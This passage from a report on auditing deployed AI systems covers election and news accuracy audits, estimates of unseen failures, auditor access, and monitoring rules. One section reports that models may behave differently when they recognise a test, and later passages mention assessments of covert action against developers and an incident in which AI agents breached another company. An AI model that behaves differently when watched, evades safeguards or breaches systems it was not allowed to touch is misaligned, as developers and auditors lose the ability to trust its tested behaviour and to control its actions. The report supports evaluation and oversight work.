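Anthropic's reply was more useful because it included how common such requests are. In a sample from late September, people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations, though the share may have risen as the election approached. Anthropic also argued that Claude's lists merely applied the criteria in the prompts. Whether the lists count as failures depends on the standard, because naming the most left-leaning candidate in each race can be a factual answer but is also very close to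 the recommendation Claude had just refused to give.

### The same questions in English and Spanish

In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, tested six models in ten states. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) wrote 15 ordinary questions and 5 adversarial ones for each state and asked each model all of them in two languages, which produced 2,400 responses. They compiled reference answers from official sources, and seven analysts graded the responses to the ordinary questions with help from a language model.

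In English, 71% of the ordinary answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish:

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 60–64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63–64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

The questions were the same in both languages, so the gap can't be explained by English and Spanish speakers asking about different things. Each model answered each question only once, so chance could explain the difference on any single question, but it is very unlikely to explain a 16-point gap across 900 pairs of answers. About 10 of the 16 points came from answers that were correct but incomplete. The other 6 came from outdated or inaccurate answers, whose share rose from 12% to 18%.

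Some models didn't search the web, which may be part of the cause. Only about a third of the answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. Answer length doesn't explain the gap, since the Spanish answers were at least as long.

Almost all the models shared several errors. Five of the six gave Arizona voters an outdated deadline of five business days after the election to fix a signature that officials can't verify. The 2026 deadline is five calendar days. A 2025 court ruling changed Pennsylvania's rule on mail ballots with a missing or wrong date, but all six models gave an outdated answer about it in at least one language. A voter who compared two chatbots would probably have found that they agreed.

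Models also left out relevant rules that they could state when asked directly. Utah asks mail voters to write four identifying digits on their ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature check. On three broader questions about voting by mail, 9 of 36 responses mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained the signature check. An auditor who asked only the direct question would have missed these omissions.

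The adversarial questions, each of which contained a false or misleading claim about elections, caused the models fewer problems than obscure but honest questions about deadlines. Models refuted the claim in 91% of English responses and 89% of Spanish ones, and endorsed it in 1% and 2%, respectively. De la Fuente and colleagues attribute this to the extensive fact-checking of well-known election claims, and they consider the result a best case because they never challenged the models' answers.

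The study has weaknesses, which its report describes clearly. The researchers tested five of the models through APIs and Meta's by hand, so Meta's results aren't strictly comparable. They also favoured states with recent rule changes and legal disputes. The failure rates don't apply to typical use, and neither do those from the BMJ Open health audit, which used deliberately difficult questions. OpenAI's voting-information partnership, described in its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), was due to begin in the autumn, after the tests.

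### Why the election audits disagree

The failure rates that auditors reported for election answers in 2026 vary widely, partly because the auditors counted different things as failures:

| Auditor | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| States United | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
| IFPG, all election questions | A clear factual error | 5.1% |
| IFPG, all election questions | A clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |
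| ISD, ordinary questions in English | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| IFPG, voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| ISD, ordinary questions in English | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% |
| Forum AI, election questions | At least one factual error | Almost 40% |

According to CyberScoop, *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI by the nonprofit States United, found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's in 2025, but none in follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. ISD's 2026 tests in the same three states found errors even in the best models' answers. States United counted faults such as a missing candidate or a wrong polling place as errors, and its questions may have given the models fewer chances to get a recently changed deadline wrong.

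The highest figure in the table comes from a study of eight models by Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI systems. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash gave election day as Pennsylvania's deadline for requesting a mail ballot, when the real deadline was a week earlier. Chatbots also misquoted candidates and officials hundreds of times.

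Counting answers with at least one error penalises long answers. If each statement independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with 3 statements has a 6% chance of containing an error, and one with 25 has a 40% chance. Forum AI and IFPG could therefore have found very different error rates even if the chatbots' individual statements were equally reliable in both studies. Differences in the questions and the graders' strictness probably affected the rates too.

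ISD found that 12% of answers about voting procedures were outdated or inaccurate, and IFPG found a similar 13.9%. But IFPG judged that 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, while ISD applied a similar description to its whole 12%. Even that figure may undercount harmful answers under ISD's own grading rules. Its graders were supposed to mark an answer as incomplete if a voter who followed it could miss a deadline, be turned away or have a ballot rejected, so the 16% of answers marked incomplete could also have led people to lose their votes.

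### Answers about the news

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages. They graded about 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

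An answer could be true and still count toward the 45% because it credited the wrong broadcaster, so the figure isn't an ordinary error rate. Journalists are well qualified to notice such mistakes, but they have a stake in the results because the assistants use their work and compete for their audience. The 20% is a better guide to how often the assistants seriously misinformed people on these questions.

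BBC audience research released at the same time found that just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, trusted AI to produce accurate news summaries. The research measured people's general expectations, so it doesn't show whether they would have been satisfied with the answers the journalists marked down, but it suggests that many younger users would have read those answers without much suspicion.

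*Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in a separate 2026 audit of news answers. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% figure depends heavily on what the graders counted as bias or a poor source. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company would welcome the chance to review the underlying data (*Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, The Star, 2026).

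Anchor Change, a newsletter by one of Forum AI's experts, described a poll in which 43% of voters who had used or might use AI for political information said they would use it to check facts. These users are poorly placed to spot its factual errors.

AI tools' answers about news can also change within days. AFP describes a false allegation against a Senate candidate that Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot all repeated when the monitoring company NewsGuard asked about it. By the time AFP ran its own test, fact-checkers had widely debunked the claim, and the tools cited them. Google and Microsoft replied that their systems had updated as better information appeared, which seems to be true but didn't help anyone who asked on the first day.

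Most of these audits compare chatbots' answers with perfect ones, but people who don't use chatbots also get some things wrong. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a rare comparison with ordinary web search, carried out with NewsGuard. Chatbots exposed users to fewer unchallenged falsehoods than search results did, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. UK AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as those who used a search engine. Giving a voter the wrong registration deadline is still a failure, but these results are a good reason not to assume that voters would be better informed without chatbots.

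### Whether ratings would have revealed the faults

The designs suit different questions, and ratings would have caught some of the faults more readily than others:

| Audit | What it could show | What it could not show | Would ratings have revealed the main fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario scribes | How vendors handled identical conversations, and how little accuracy counted | Error rates in real consultations | Perhaps for a wrong drug, less often for an omission |
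| IFPG | Wrong voting rules shortly before an election | How many voters relied on them | Rarely before the deadline had passed |
| ISD | The effect of language on identical questions | How stable each answer is | Very unlikely |
| EBU and BBC | Faults across many countries and languages | Whether readers believed the faulty answers | Sometimes for missing sources, rarely for invented details |

The last column is a judgement based on what users can see, since none of these audits measured how often users notice errors. Of the three groups, doctors are best able to notice errors because they heard the conversation that the scribe recorded. An operator might learn something useful by asking them to rate each note's accuracy separately from how much time it saved. Voters are much less able to notice errors, because they usually learn that a deadline was wrong only after it has passed.

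The gap between English and Spanish would be especially hard to detect from satisfaction scores. ISD found that 29% of English answers and 45% of Spanish answers were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. If users noticed 5% of these failures, gave those a thumbs-down and gave every other answer a thumbs-up, the thumbs-up share would be 98.6% in English and 97.8% in Spanish. An operator would need about 4,400 ratings in each language for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If Spanish speakers noticed only 3% of failures, perhaps because their answers more often left something out than stated something false, the Spanish score would be 98.7%, slightly higher than the English one.

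For NPR's lists of candidates, satisfaction ratings would probably have been misleading. A voter in a hurry is likely to be pleased by a quick list and annoyed by a second refusal, so Gemini, the only one of the five chatbots that kept refusing, would have looked like the worst.

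## What can an audit miss, and what access does an auditor need?

An audit report lists the failures the auditors found, but the operator also needs a rough idea of how many they missed. The operator can estimate this by having two teams audit the same system separately and comparing their lists. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch carries the mark.

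### Estimating what nobody found

Suppose one team finds 40 kinds of failure in the tax assistant and another finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 30 kinds are 30% of the total, so there are about 100. In general,

total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that the two teams found and m is the number they have in common. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 kinds, so about 42 remain unseen. An overlap of 12 is small, though, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 65 to 130 kinds in total. Anywhere from 7 to 72 could remain unseen.

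The formula assumes that a failure found by one team is no more or less likely to be found by the other. Teams that use the same tools break this assumption. Suppose the assistant has 200 kinds of failure, and both teams rely on an AI judge that can recognise only half of them. Among those 100, the teams find 40 and 30, with 12 in common. These counts are the same as before, so the estimate is again 100, but neither team has found 142 of the 200 kinds. Using two different judges may not help much, since AI judges tend to make the same mistakes.

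Even when two teams are independent, the overlap between their findings will usually give too low an estimate of how many kinds of failure exist, because some kinds are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 100 kinds, half of them easy to find and half hard. The first team finds 70% of the easy ones, the second finds 50% of them, and each finds 10% of the hard ones. The teams then find 40 and 30 kinds, with about 18 in common, so the estimated total is 67 (40 × 30 ÷ 18). Together they have found 52, so they would conclude that 15 kinds remain unseen, when the real number is 48.

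The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on tax and the other on benefits, they will find few of the same failures, and an overlap of 6 would double the estimate to 200. The estimate also rises if the teams describe one failure in different words and it is counted as two. A sensible arrangement is to have both teams cover the whole system with different methods, for example with benefits advisers probing it and tax specialists reading real conversations. A third person can then match the lists.

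Capture-recapture counts a failure that affects one person a year the same as one that affects hundreds a week. To estimate the share of answers that contain unseen kinds of failure, an auditor can use a rule that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The chance that the next answer contains a new kind of failure is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of answers checked. If 9 kinds turn up exactly once in 400 randomly chosen answers, the chance is about 2.25%. At that rate, about 2,250 answers a week contain a kind of failure the audit hasn't seen, which is more than a third of the assistant's errors.

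*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* provides an upper bound on this chance that stays valid no matter when the tester stops. The bound held more than 95% of the time in the study's experiments, including one where a single session could contain several kinds of failure. In that experiment, an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, sorted the failures into 451 categories. The bound can't cover failures that the reviewer doesn't recognise as failures.

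A clean result can also be much weaker evidence than it looks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the largest factor by which one test result can change a reasonable person's belief. For example, an assistant that never makes a certain error is about 56 times as likely to pass 400 checks as one that makes it once in 100 answers, but only 1.04 times as likely as one that makes it once in 10,000. Passing all 400 checks is therefore almost no evidence against a failure that rare. Kaur examined eight sets of tests and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

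### When a model recognises a test

A test may also miss failures because the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how well models recognise tests, points out that this can make a model's behaviour look better or worse than it is in real use. A model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

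Models can often recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models as they read test prompts and prompts from ordinary use. For all six, a simple classifier could tell the two apart from this activity, with an AUC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. The information is therefore present inside the models, but this doesn't show that they use it. Longterm Wiki, a machine-generated reference site, gives recognition rates of 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22% for the older Claude Opus 4.1. These figures are a poor guide to current rates because they are second-hand and both models are now old.

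The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that such recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The same paper describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

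Most of this research concerns misbehaviour such as deception, and it is less clear how much recognising a test affects a model's factual accuracy. A model that has the wrong income limit for childcare support can't correct it just by recognising a test, but it might search the guidance more thoroughly or add more caveats. Auditors of the tax assistant should at least avoid questions that look like exam questions.

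### Tests built from real conversations

A more thorough solution is to build the test from real use. OpenAI did this in the deployment simulations described earlier, in which a new model wrote the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations. According to Longterm Wiki, models recognised an earlier set of OpenAI evaluations from December 2025, also based on real traffic, as tests far less often than they did conventional ones. This is plausible because the prompts came from real users.

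Williams and colleagues also argue that conventional test sets may be too narrow to cover every use that could lead a new model to misbehave. They still consider conventional tests crucial for finding rare, severe failures, since the conversations that the team replays may not include a dangerous request. A replay that replaces only one reply also can't show how the conversation would have continued after the new model's response.

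OpenAI suggests that the method could measure any property of a deployed model, so an auditor could use it to measure accuracy. Before the tax assistant's operator adopts a new model, the auditor could have that model answer 400 of last week's questions and ask specialists to grade the answers. This requires access to real conversations, which few outside auditors have.

### What each level of access allows

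| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface only | Ask questions with known answers, probe for failures, repeat questions daily | Tell which version answered, or estimate the error rate in real use |
| Interface with version and settings disclosed | Link a change in quality to an update, and let others repeat the test | See what real users ask |
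| Usage logs | Take random samples, compare groups of users, count a known failure | Learn how the operator trained the system or what its own tests found |
| Staff-like access | Examine training, internal tests and past incidents, and interview staff | See or publish whatever the agreement excludes |

An auditor who has only the public interface can still find serious errors, as the audits of voting information did. But the operator may change the system unannounced during the audit. Suppose the auditor asks the tax assistant the same 400 questions every week, and about 20 answers normally switch between right and wrong by chance. If 40 switch one week, the operator has almost certainly changed something, but the auditor can't tell whether it was the model, its standing instructions, the search tool or the guidance pages. The operator may also be testing two versions at once, and the auditor's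 account may get one while most of the public gets the other.

Disclosing the version would solve much of this problem with little burden on the operator. The auditor also needs to know the settings, because an update to the search tool can change the answers even if the model's name stays the same. OpenAI similarly argues that an AI agent's performance depends on the tools, memory and other software around the model. An operator could number each combination of model, instructions and tools, record that number with every answer, and keep old versions available until the audit ends.

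### Reading logs without exposing users

Access to logs is the most useful addition for estimating the error rate, because it lets the auditor randomly sample real answers. The auditor should choose the sample, since an operator who chose it could leave out embarrassing conversations.

Logs from users who have agreed to share their data may not represent all users. In its simulations, OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data, and automatically removed identifying information first. Suppose 30% of the tax assistant's users refuse, perhaps because their finances are complicated, and the assistant gets 10% of their questions wrong. If the overall error rate is 6%, the rate among users whose logs the auditor can see is about 4.3%. Sampling more of those logs would not correct the difference.

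Removing personal details from conversations can hide errors from an auditor. A tax answer may be wrong only because the user earns £101,000, and an auditor who sees "[amount]" can't check it. Replacing the salary with a nearby figure could make a wrong answer look right. It would be safer to remove names and addresses, keep the facts that affect the answer, and have specialists read the conversations on the operator's premises.

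Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, lets analysts study conversations without reading them. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries and describes each group, and analysts see only groups large enough not to identify anyone. An auditor could use a system like this to find out what people ask about and divide the traffic into slices.

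It would be less useful for finding wrong answers. A summary such as "user asks about childcare support after a pay rise" doesn't show whether the assistant mentioned the income limit. The minimum group size also hides rare failures. If the system showed only groups of at least 50 conversations, ten families a week who got the same costly answer would not appear as a separate group. The auditor would still need specialists to read a sample of the original conversations.

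### Evaluators inside AI companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets evaluators examine the material and publish evidence and conclusions. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ considerably:

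| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
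| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Material that OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the fullest account of METR's terms, which Anthropic compares to those of examiners who work permanently inside large banks. The terms exclude customer data, so an auditor with similar access could read internal safety reports but not the conversations in which users got wrong answers. An auditor checking the tax assistant for everyday errors would learn more from 400 complete conversations than from staff-like access.

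OpenAI's terms have drawn more criticism, partly because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that assessors have very narrow scopes and no access to the company's internal messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

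Von Arx's objection seems right for an open-ended search, since assessors can't request a document they don't know exists. It is weaker for a narrow task. Transluce, for example, will spend six weeks reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Access to the tests, their results and the people who wrote them may be enough for that review.

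Lack of time can limit an audit as much as lack of access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers wrote that the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Reading a single week of the tax assistant's answers at five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours, so an auditor with full access to the logs would still have to rely on sampling or an AI judge.

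These arrangements mainly concern severe risks, such as models that deceive their developers or escape their control. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. None of the four projects would check everyday answers, such as whether ChatGPT gives the right deadline for a tax return.

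### Who decides what the auditor can publish

An operator that can block publication of audits can make its system look better without changing any audit's results. If it commissions five audits and approves only the two favourable ones for publication, readers can't know that the other three exist.

Anthropic's terms for evaluators fall into three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Organisations that carry out narrow reviews, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, are on the lowest tier and need the company's permission to publish. Evaluators on the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR, the only evaluator on the top tier, can also comment publicly on whether redactions were justified.

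A separate METR project shows how much redaction can matter even when the company has no veto. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to say so, and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

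That may be a good reason to withhold details of how to build powerful models, but it hardly applies to a tax assistant's error rate. The auditor has to protect users' personal information but can still publish the rate, the sampling method and examples with the personal details changed. Before the audit begins, the contract should guarantee the auditor's right to publish these and to state what the operator withheld.

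Under its agreement, Apollo also can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi quotes this rule in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The restriction protects OpenAI from mistaken remarks by individual employees, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that exists only in people's memories.

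### What rules require after release

The EU AI Act requires more than complaints and ratings, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 72, providers of these systems must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The data must let them evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements, which include accuracy and robustness. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article as amended in July.

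A provider that waited for complaints would not be collecting data actively. One that surveyed users every week might claim to be doing so, but satisfaction scores can't establish whether answers are accurate. The article doesn't specify how to check accuracy, and it doesn't require random samples, reference answers or an outside auditor. The European Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026, but the amended text instead requires it to issue guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027.

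The amendments also delayed the requirements that monitoring is meant to check. These requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as education and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and toys. The amendments didn't delay the monitoring article itself, but there is little for monitoring to check until those requirements apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* describes the monitoring rules as in force with a grace period.

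Systems already in use before those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The list of high-risk uses covers systems that help authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits, but probably not an assistant that only explains the rules. The provider of an EU version of the invented tax assistant might therefore have no duty under Article 72, even though a wrong explanation can stop someone from applying for a benefit.

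The Act's incident-reporting rules don't fill the gap. Providers of high-risk systems must normally report a serious incident, such as serious harm to someone's health or property, within 15 days of becoming aware of it. A failure that neither the user nor the provider notices doesn't trigger this deadline. Regulators can obtain technical documentation, training and testing data, and in some cases source code, but these powers don't extend to independent auditors.

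In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has studied monitoring but has not required it. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops with practitioners and a literature review. RadarFirst's *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve* lists the report's six categories of monitoring as functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Accuracy would belong mainly under functionality, while whether users notice errors is closer to human factors.

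According to a summary by the consultancy iason, the difficulties NIST identified include detecting when a model's behaviour has drifted, collecting reliable reference answers and combining logs from several systems. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. Rao and colleagues describe these gaps and suggest further research, but their report does not require operators to monitor anything beyond thumbs-up ratings.
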